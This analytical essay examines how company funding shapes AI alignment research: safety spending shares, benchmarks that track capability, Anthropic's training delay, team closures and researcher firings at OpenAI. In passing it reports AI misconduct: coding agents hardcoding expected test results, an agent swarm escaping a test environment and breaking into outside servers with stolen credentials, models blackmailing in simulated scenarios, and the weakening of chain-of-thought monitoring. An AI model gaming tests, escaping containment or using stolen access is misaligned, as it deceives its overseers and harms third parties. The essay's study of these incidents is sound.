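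The field has also grown quickly. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 safety papers at major AI venues in 2020 (0.5 percent of all accepted papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). It does not give separate counts for companies and universities.

Staff figures are rougher. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) estimated that 373 people worked on safety at four companies, about 3.4 percent of their staff. It did not define "safety role", which could include alignment researchers, content moderators and policy staff. Informal estimates for the whole field in 2025 come to about 1,100 full-time workers, roughly 600 of them technical, and the people who compile them have repeatedly raised their figures for earlier years.

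A team's share of a company's staff may also differ greatly from its share of spending. A team with 3 percent of the researchers might use much more or much less than 3 percent of the computing, which is a major expense. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion.

### An invented company's safety share

In a hypothetical example, a company spends 1,000 on research: 800 on making its models more capable, 150 on preference training and 50 on a team that studies dangers no customer has encountered. The next year it doubles its spending on preference training to 300 and changes nothing else, so the total rises to 1,150.

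| How preference training counts | Safety share, first year | Safety share, second year |
|---|---|---|
| All as product work | 5% | 4% |
| Half as each | 12.5% | 17% |
| All as safety | 20% | 30% |

The company can use its accounts to say that its safety share has risen by half, while a critic can use the same accounts to say that it has fallen. Counting half the cost as safety spending is no more objective, as analysts of biodefense found when 88 percent of the money they counted went to programmes that also had other goals.

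A better method would count only what the company spends because of safety. Suppose customer demand alone would have justified 130 of the first year's 150. The other 20 is the marginal cost of the safety goal, and the safety share is 7 percent. But outsiders can't observe what the company would have spent without that goal, and its managers may not know either.

### Whether safety scores measure more than capability

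Another way to separate the two purposes is to look at results instead of budgets. If scores on a safety benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) rise whenever models become more capable, ordinary product development will improve them anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic measurement of this relationship. Its title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress in safety.

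They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation and gave each model a single capabilities score.

Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation with capability is hard to distinguish from another capability test. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low. In every row of the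 table, a higher score means safer behaviour.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Quality of conversation, by human standards | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Users' votes between two models' answers | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
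| Equal treatment of different groups | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not flattering the user by agreeing | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. These benchmarks included the two tests of how much people like a model's answers, which preference training tries to improve. Scores for flattery and dangerous knowledge got worse as models became more capable.

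These correlations do not prove that capability causes the higher safety scores, because companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training. A benchmark that tracks capability across many models can still show a real improvement in one of them. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as a GPT-3 model of the same size, so size cannot explain the gain. Ren and colleagues accept such controlled comparisons in principle but warn that developers tend to abandon the controls once a benchmark becomes popular.

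"Around half" is also a share of benchmarks, not of money or researchers. The benchmarks leave out areas without established tests, such as research on how models work internally. Ren and colleagues' data show that popular tests of alignment mostly measure something else, which leaves open whether the underlying problem is real. The data therefore don't support their broader claim that alignment theory is counterproductive as a guide to research.

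Later studies support the distinction between what a model knows and how it behaves. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models misuse dangerous tools and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics agreed more closely with capability tests than with one another, which fits the high figure for ETHICS. The same was true of bias tests, although Ren and colleagues had found them generally distinct from capability. The results of one bias measure were more like those of a reasoning test, yet companies often report it as their only bias result when releasing a model.

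Desai and colleagues also found that safety is not a single quantity. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests often gave conflicting results, and models that did well on them also tended to refuse more harmless requests. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring method was a better predictor than a shared subject of how similarly two tests ranked the models.

Wang and colleagues measured capability with GPQA, which Ren and colleagues had examined as a safety benchmark in *Safetywashing*. Among 20 models, those with higher knowledge scores did better at ordinary customer service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. Among 21 models, those with higher knowledge scores were more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety. That correlation weakened to −0.16 with 40 models. An apparent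 trade-off between two safety benchmarks among seven models also disappeared among 18. The weaker correlations in *Safetywashing*, such as −0.31 for jailbreaks, could therefore be due to chance, but those near 0.8 or −0.9 are too strong for that.

Models from different developers also differed in safety when their knowledge scores were similar. This suggests, but does not prove, that safe behaviour depends partly on a company's choices and does not follow automatically from capability.

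### Which topics depend on commercial budgets

Judging by publication counts, companies directly pay for perhaps a fifth to a third of published safety research. Their share is highest in work that changes or tests a leading model, which few other organisations can afford to build. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' safety papers increasingly focused on aligning and testing models, mostly before release. Customers give companies a reason to fund much of this work, particularly preference training.

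Companies have less commercial reason to study faults that customers may not notice or may even enjoy, such as flattery. After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues counted 6 company papers on flattery, persuasion and related behaviour, compared with 16 from universities. A company may still pay for safety work that adds nothing to capability, because it could lose customers and face new laws if its model helps somebody build a weapon.

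Research on bias and on harm in everyday use depends much less on company money. The universities produced 53 papers on medical uses and 53 on misinformation, while the companies produced 9 and 8. The universities' main difficulty here is that only the companies hold full records of how people use their products.

Most researchers who publish safety work would still have an employer if AI companies stopped funding it. Without access to the companies' models, though, they could study only models that anyone can download and run, many of which also came from companies.

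## The case for doing alignment research inside AI companies

The most advanced AI models exist only because companies build them, whereas asteroids would exist whether or not NASA mapped galaxies. The host budget therefore pays for what alignment researchers study as well as for their equipment. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says a major reason for founding the company was that safety research needs "frontier" models, the most capable of their time, and therefore an organisation that can build them and also cares about safety.

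Supporters of doing alignment research inside AI companies argue that researchers there can study unreleased models, use more computing power than any grant could buy, and put their findings directly into products. They also argue that companies have a commercial reason to pay for the research, because they need systems that follow instructions. The first three arguments are strong for some kinds of research, but the commercial one covers only part of the problem.

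### Access to unreleased models

Most outsiders can only send text to a company's model and read its replies. Anthropic argues that interpretability research (working out what a model computes internally), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all require more access than this. Interpretability matters most if a model has learned to pass safety tests without being safe. Its answers would look the same as a well-behaved model's, so researchers would have to examine the models' internals to tell the two apart.

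Anthropic's conclusion that researchers must develop AI systems in-house to do such work is too broad, because anyone can do all three kinds of research on a model they can download. Anthropic's own early successes with interpretability in language models came from small models.

In-house researchers have the clearest advantage before a model is released. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety rules. It added that testing such models internally was becoming riskier. Outsiders could not have checked Astra at that stage unless OpenAI gave them access.

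In 2026, Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to review internal data and interview staff, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, add that METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and that it guessed AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Researchers without access to the company's records could not have estimated the speedup in the same way. But METR's staff do not work for Anthropic, so the example supports giving researchers access, not necessarily employing them.

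### Computing power

Anthropic expects some dangerous behaviour to appear only in systems close to human ability. It also says some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge a difficult question.

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and helped invent training from human feedback, learned from his own projects how much model size matters. In 2017 he and a colleague tried the method on a small language model, but the results were not promising enough to continue. A larger team completed the first language-model version in 2019. Christiano then expected debate and related methods to give interesting results on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but later judged that he had been off by a factor of about 100. A university group that could afford only the smaller model might have concluded that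 the methods did not work.

Such research adds little cost for a company that has already trained the model. A group without GPT-3 would have had to train it first, which took more than 50 times as much computing as the last two stages of InstructGPT's training. In 2023 Anthropic expected the computing used for the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years, which would put them even further beyond what a grant could pay for.

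This makes safety researchers dependent on the success of capabilities research. *The Checklist*, a plan for AI safety written from inside Anthropic, treats a shortage of computing power or a badly failed training run as a threat to the company's safety work. The reasoning is sound up to a point, but it doesn't specify when a model is capable enough to study, so it could justify building each new model.

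### Putting findings into products

Human-feedback training moved from research to product within OpenAI. After 2019, Christiano's team refined the method until it seemed ready for commercial use. Some members then applied it to the company's products and formed a separate team, which produced InstructGPT. Outsiders could have published the same method, but they could not have trained the model on customers' prompts or replaced the version that customers were using.

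Anthropic made a faster change in 2026, after its AI model, Claude, took unauthorised actions. Anthropic paused some training environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened the barriers meant to contain the model. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. An independent researcher could have recommended these changes but had no authority to order them.

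Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claims that such practices also spread to rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them this. The effect is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers, but the evidence is Amodei's own account, and he reports that rivals became interested in the practices, not that they adopted them.

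### Which problems customers will pay to solve

A company can have commercial reasons to want an agent that does honest work, even if it is not worried about catastrophe. Some coding agents have written the expected test results directly into a program so that it passes its tests without working. The commercial argument is convincing for this fault and for leaks of customers' personal data, because customers have an obvious reason to prefer an agent that does neither.

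In *Paul Christiano*, an interview introduced by Patel (2026), Christiano expects work on "reward hacks", tricks that earn a high score without doing the task, to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

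Hidden deception is a harder case. A business would not knowingly give its accounts to an agent that might be working against it, so it has a reason to want research on detecting deception. But a developer could spend the same money making its model faster or cheaper, which customers would notice immediately, while they cannot easily reward a company for finding a fault they have never seen. Demand for this research would probably rise after a public incident, and would be weakest if the model hid its deception well.

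Anthropic acknowledges that some alignment methods may have no commercial value yet, because they are inefficient or will become useful only with more capable systems. It may still fund them as preparation for its future products. This justification is stronger for problems the company expects soon than for problems that might arise after several generations of models or never.

Theoretical guarantees are even further from a product. A proof that a training method cannot produce a certain kind of failure might be extremely valuable, but customers have little reason to pay for years of work that may not produce one. Theorists also need a company's computers and unreleased models less. Christiano himself left OpenAI in 2021 to return to theory, and now heads the Alignment Research Center. One researcher's career is weak evidence about what companies will fund, but it fits the view that companies'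 advantages are greatest for experimental work.

The conflict with sales is greatest if alignment turns out to be nearly impossible. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that research testing whether alignment methods really work would then be needed to make a very strong case for halting the development of advanced AI, and it promised to "sound the alarm." A company might keep such a promise on principle, but its customers will not pay for research to prove that it should stop making its product.

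### Whether human-feedback research sped up capabilities

Critics of in-house research object that it can hasten the development of dangerous systems by making today's systems more useful and profitable. Their main example is human-feedback training, because OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. Some think safety researchers should have left the method to product teams, who needed it anyway, and worked on the problems it does not solve.

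Christiano answered these objections in 2023 by arguing that researchers cannot easily study the failures of a method nobody has built, or persuade others to take those failures seriously. Before 2017, many researchers thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so the first task was to show it could work.

He thought the effect on the speed of AI progress was small. Companies could do nearly as well by training models to imitate good answers, and they would have adopted human feedback once it mattered commercially. Safety researchers were also a small part of the field and were not trying to accelerate it. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early work on language models, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He added that deliberately keeping models less useful might only lead people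 to underestimate them, causing investment to rise more abruptly later.

One critic replied that human feedback was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had drawn about $10 billion into AI and started a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano credited ChatGPT's success more to a better underlying model, a convenient chat page and free access. They disagreed less than this suggests. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, while the critic estimated about 8 to 16 weeks. Both figures are guesses about the effect of the whole product, and human feedback accounts for only part of that effect.

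If companies would have developed the method anyway, then developing it early had smaller benefits as well as smaller harms. If OpenAI's safety researchers brought it forward by a year, that gave them an extra year to study its failures and product developers an extra year to use it. Christiano said the objection he found most compelling was that much of the follow-up research did not work until models were larger, so safety researchers could have waited. That makes the early work harder to justify on safety grounds than its defenders usually admit. The objection is weaker against similar research now, because companies already use human feedback and will keep improving it for their own reasons.

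Anthropic maintains that the method "really" was safety research. It says the method made possible its own Constitutional AI, which relies more on AI feedback and less on human feedback. The company also took some steps to avoid speeding up the field. It generally does not publish capabilities research. After training the first version of Claude in spring 2022, it used the model for safety research and waited to release it until the gap with publicly available models had narrowed. But Amodei acknowledged in November 2026 that a leading company accelerates the whole field.

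### The training delay of November 2026

Amodei had called for slower progress in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks would give staff time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay and he would extend it if this work went too slowly.

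Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It had already moved dozens of others indefinitely. The transfer was large compared with Olson's rough estimate of 373 safety staff at four AI companies, although many of those who moved may be working on security rather than alignment.

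Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

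The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much these measures would slow the technology itself. The table gives its median estimates (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The waiting-period figures assume that developers follow the rule the whole time AI is speeding up its own development.

| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
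| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| The same wait of 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

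A postponement of two or three days is only 5 to 7 percent of six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even double the figure would be less than a week. The estimate is compatible with Amodei's view that the delay is damaging. A company can fall behind its rivals by starting one large training run late, even if research at all of them continues to bring dangerous capabilities closer almost as fast as before.

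Other forecasts also suggest that the measures would delay superintelligence only briefly. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. In September, Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

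These forecasts don't account for what the staff do with the time. Better protection against theft could matter a great deal even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. Christiano wants companies to pause progress in algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets, because a country that stole them could continue after the original developer had stopped. Anthropic's delay serves part of that purpose, but the company is not pausing its research on algorithms.

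It is also hard to tell how much commercial work Anthropic gave up. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the pause was a normal gap between training runs. The question is reasonable because Anthropic had released two new models on November 9, though the staff transfers suggest the pause was more than that. Investors did not appear alarmed. The company's shares, which had begun trading 11 days earlier, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, although other news may have contributed.

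The delay shows that a host can put other goals ahead of its main project. Anthropic held back its main product to improve security and alignment, whereas American officials removed climate sensors in 2006 to protect a weather programme. But the weather programme was far over budget, while Anthropic had just raised $81 billion by selling shares, so its decision is weak evidence of what it would do if money ran short.

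The decision was also voluntary, and Anthropic can end the delay when its own managers are satisfied. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, had similarly criticized AI companies' earlier slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) in September that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

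## The case that company funding costs alignment research its independence

An AI company builds and sells the system whose dangers its alignment researchers study. If they find a serious fault, the company may have to delay a product or warn its customers. In the earlier cases the host usually had nothing to fear from the results, since astronomers do not create asteroids and weather agencies do not cause the warming that their satellites record. Hazard research suffered in those cases because the host neglected it or ran short of money.

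Critics of company funding argue that this conflict of interest weakens all four parts of independence: choosing questions, publishing unwelcome findings, using the necessary models and data, and continuing when the funder's interests change. Their best evidence concerns the last of these. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team, which reportedly got far less and broke up within a year. The evidence that companies suppress findings about alignment is much weaker, partly because outsiders seldom hear of results that a company decides not to publish.

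### How sponsors affect drug trials

Drug companies are a closer comparison than space agencies because, like AI companies, they pay for research on the safety of what they sell. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence. Each paper compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

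Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies were favourable, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would be. In the six papers that also examined whether studies' conclusions agreed with their results, agreement was 0.83 times as likely when a company was the sponsor (0.70 to 0.98).

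Standard checks for bias, such as whether a trial assigned patients to treatments at random, did not explain the difference. A sponsor can pass those checks and still influence the result through the question it asks, the results it publishes and how it describes them. For example, a company can run a flawless trial that compares its drug with a weak competitor. An AI company could likewise run a flawless test of a model's honesty that covers only situations it trained the model to handle.

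The review does not prove that sponsorship causes favourable results, because companies may mostly pay for large trials of drugs they already expect to work. It also gives no overall figure for how much sponsorship inflates a drug's apparent benefit, because Lundh and colleagues found the nineteen papers that had measured this too different to combine. The pattern also appears in newer trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 company-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of those funded only by companies and 80 percent of those with mixed funding.

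The size of any bias in alignment research is hard to predict because the field differs from drug trials. Much of it resembles basic science, and *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that less is known about how company money affects basic science. The direction of the bias is also less obvious. A drug company gains when its drug looks safe, but some sceptics think AI companies talk about danger to make their products seem all-powerful, as the Associated Press noted in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Company funding could therefore exaggerate some hazards and hide others. A review like Cochrane's would be difficult, because company and independent researchers seldom run the same test on the same unreleased model.

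### Which questions companies study

The publication counts by Strauss and colleagues are only weak evidence that companies avoid awkward alignment questions. The companies in their sample published about half as many safety papers as the universities, but about a sixth as many on medical uses and on misinformation. On flattery, persuasion and related behaviour, which are closer to alignment, they published only one or two fewer papers than their overall output would predict.

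A count of topics cannot show how much effort a company puts into a problem, or how much it should. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because falling behind is too damaging. Benton left Anthropic in August 2026 to join the evaluation nonprofit METR.

OpenAI did let its staff study at least one commercially awkward question. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff can monitor this "chain of thought" for signs of misconduct. A new design might make a model more capable but its reasoning harder to follow. Tomek Korbak worked on why this monitoring had become less effective in OpenAI's Astra models, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI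 had just fired.

The three wanted OpenAI and its rivals to stop any development that would make monitoring even harder. They also quoted a senior colleague, Jakub Pachocki, who had publicly called the ability to monitor models "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". OpenAI had allowed the research and acknowledged the problem, but neither step committed it to giving up a more capable design.

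### Limits on publication

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers, including a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. Former researchers said the company was especially reluctant to publish innovations that rivals could use, or results that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors'. A person close to the company replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

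A company that holds back a paper to keep a capabilities method secret may slow a dangerous race, but holding one back because it contains an unflattering comparison protects only the company.

Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more hesitant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that at least two members of its economics team had left. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should still discuss hard subjects but, as a leading builder of AI, also had to take responsibility for the outcomes. His reply describes the conflict of interest well. But the dispute was over research on jobs, so it is only indirect evidence about alignment research.

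OpenAI also once threatened, in its exit papers, to take back shares that departing employees had already earned unless they agreed not to disparage the company. After Vox disclosed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements. The threat could still have kept people quiet, since they had no way of knowing that OpenAI would not carry it out. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, describes similar exit terms without naming a company.

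Some current employees criticise their employers openly. In September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly replied that the researcher was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). At OpenAI, 394 employees signed a petition for slower AI development. These are strong signs that staff can express opinions. But Hubinger did not need company data to say he was worried, whereas a researcher who wants to publish an experiment on an unreleased model needs the company's permission.

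### Access that a company can withdraw

Employees can study models that outsiders cannot, but they lose that access when they lose their jobs. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate and made Korbak the technical contact. METR released a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI fired Korbak and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

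Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. He added that talking to METR was his job. Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email account, which she had used for recruiting. Korbak and colleagues write that she had asked the IT department to remove her access, that it failed to do so, and that she reported it within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning easy to monitor and believed OpenAI had put its corporate interests ahead of safety.

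OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company gave no further details publicly.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Korbak's dismissal matters most for independence. He and his colleagues say OpenAI was still writing its rules for such an investigation while he worked on it. If so, other employees cannot know how much they may safely tell an auditor. If he broke a clear rule, OpenAI may have been right to fire him. Either way, the company under investigation decided which of its employees could talk to the investigators, and on what terms.

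The three feared that OpenAI would use their firings to justify giving METR less access. Altman had promised on September 12 to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. That would be far better than what most outsiders have, but the company can end an employee's access, as it did when a security guard took Korbak's badge.

### The computing promise and the teams that closed

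The 2006 cuts to NPOESS showed how quickly a host can drop hazard work when its own programme is in trouble. OpenAI's main alignment team, by contrast, collapsed while the company was growing rapidly.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. The team got about 1 to 2 percent, on some of the oldest hardware, according to a New Yorker investigation that Tech Brew summarises. Both of its leaders left in May 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, who had helped invent training from human preferences, wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*).

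OpenAI's promise was ambiguous. It covered 20 percent of the computing that the company had secured by then, over four years. If the company's computing had since tripled, a fifth of the original machines would be about 7 percent of the new total, several times what the team reportedly got. But if OpenAI meant a fixed amount of work spread evenly over the four years, the team's yearly share would be 5 percent of the original computing and less than 2 percent of the new total. The reported figure might then not have broken the promise, though few people who heard "20 percent" would have expected so little.

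OpenAI has since closed two more teams with related work.

| Team | Ended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Its senior adviser, Miles Brundage, left, and other departments absorbed the team |
| Mission Alignment | February 2026 | OpenAI reassigned its seven members and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist" |

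OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team after sixteen months, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), which calls it the successor to the superalignment team. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) also treats it as a dedicated alignment team. Both probably overstate the similarity between the two teams, because the Mission Alignment team's main job was to promote OpenAI's mission among its staff and the public. OpenAI called the closure a routine reorganisation. The team had only seven members, who all kept jobs at the company, so its closure was a much smaller loss to alignment research than the superalignment team's.

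A company can also close a team and keep the research. OpenAI still employed people to study alignment in 2026, including Korbak and Balesni. Staff numbers matter more than team names, and they fell in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety were left by August, and described those who had gone as "individually giving up". Altman later told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which is much vaguer than its earlier commitment of a fifth of its computing.

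### Weaker commitments and the departures of 2026

Safety researchers have more influence when their employer has promised in advance to act on what they find. Several AI companies had promised to pause development if their models reached specified levels of danger. In July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risks, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped these promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". If a company can change the threshold once a model approaches it, the company no longer has to pause after a worrying test result.

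Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly using public documents. Anthropic came first with a C+. Several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, so their grades are partly opinion. Changes to a company's written promises are easier to check.

Some who left in 2026 thought the companies were moving too fast for safety work to keep up. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation Hubinger supported, said Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people. He had worked on making models more capable, so his account is better evidence of the companies' priorities than of how they treated alignment researchers. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

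David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an October essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI relied on finding problems after release and then improving its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). He wanted safeguards as rigorous as a nuclear power plant's. OpenAI replied that it continued to strengthen its safety and security practices.

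Resignations are a poor measure of how common a problem is, because satisfied employees rarely publish their reasons for staying. Former employees may also be bitter or have a new cause to promote. But Coxon, Robinson and Benton held different jobs at two rival companies, and they agree that competition leaves too little room for caution. Hubinger's support for Coxon carries extra weight because he had not left.

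### Bengio's argument for leaving

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose work on deep learning helped make today's AI possible, addressed an essay to the researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (Bengio, 2026), he accepts that company employees have far more information and resources than the public, but argues that their safety work still does too little to slow a dangerous race, because it sometimes conflicts with the company's aim of making its next model easier to release. The chief executives themselves warn about the risks, but shareholders, profits and fear of rivals limit what they do. A safety researcher who stays may therefore be helping the race more than restraining it.

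The usual objection to leaving is that somebody less careful would take the job. Benton reports that many safety researchers feel trapped by this choice. The objection has some force, particularly for a researcher who can delay a release or expose a fault nobody else has noticed, but much less for someone whose findings the company publishes without acting on them. Whether to leave depends on how often inside researchers change a company's decisions, which neither Bengio nor his opponents can measure from outside.

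Bengio also has an interest in the outcome. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that builds AI intended to be safe by design, and he writes that it needs more people. If many employees left the AI companies, organisations like his would gain skilled staff, but the companies would have fewer employees who understand the dangers and might report them.

His account of his own career suggests a subtler loss of independence. Nobody censored him, but for years he played down warnings about AI because he needed to believe that his research was harmless. He was a university professor at the time, so researchers outside companies can deceive themselves in this way too. But a company adds a salary, shares and colleagues who depend on the same product, which all make an unwelcome conclusion harder to accept.

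### Published faults and unpublished ones

AI companies often report faults in their own models, and this is the best evidence against the claim that funding silences researchers. The InstructGPT paper reported that OpenAI's new model followed harmful instructions more readily than its predecessor. Anthropic published tests in which a model in a simulated office used a manager's private information for blackmail. In the summer of 2026, both companies announced that their models had broken out of tests and gained access to real computer systems. They also publish system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, and Robinson spent years writing OpenAI's.

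Some of these disclosures are better evidence of openness than others. Hugging Face owned the servers that OpenAI's agents broke into, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping the incident secret. The blackmail took place in a simulation inside Anthropic, and outsiders would probably never have known about it if the company had said nothing. Publishing that result therefore shows more willingness to report bad news.

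Even an impressive list of published faults doesn't show how many faults a company found. Suppose two companies each publish ten papers, each on a different fault in their own models. If one found 12 faults worth reporting and the other found 40, the first published 83 percent of its findings and the second 25 percent. Readers would see only the ten papers from each, and the second company might even look more open if its published faults were more dramatic.

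Counting what the companies withheld would require records they do not routinely publish. The most useful would be a register in which researchers entered each safety study before they knew its result, as medical researchers do with many clinical trials. Outsiders could then check whether worrying results were less likely to be published than reassuring ones. A log of publication reviews would also help if it recorded every refusal, delay and major change, with the reason. Some reasons would be good, since a paper that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards could help criminals, and a company may need time to fix the fault before publishing.

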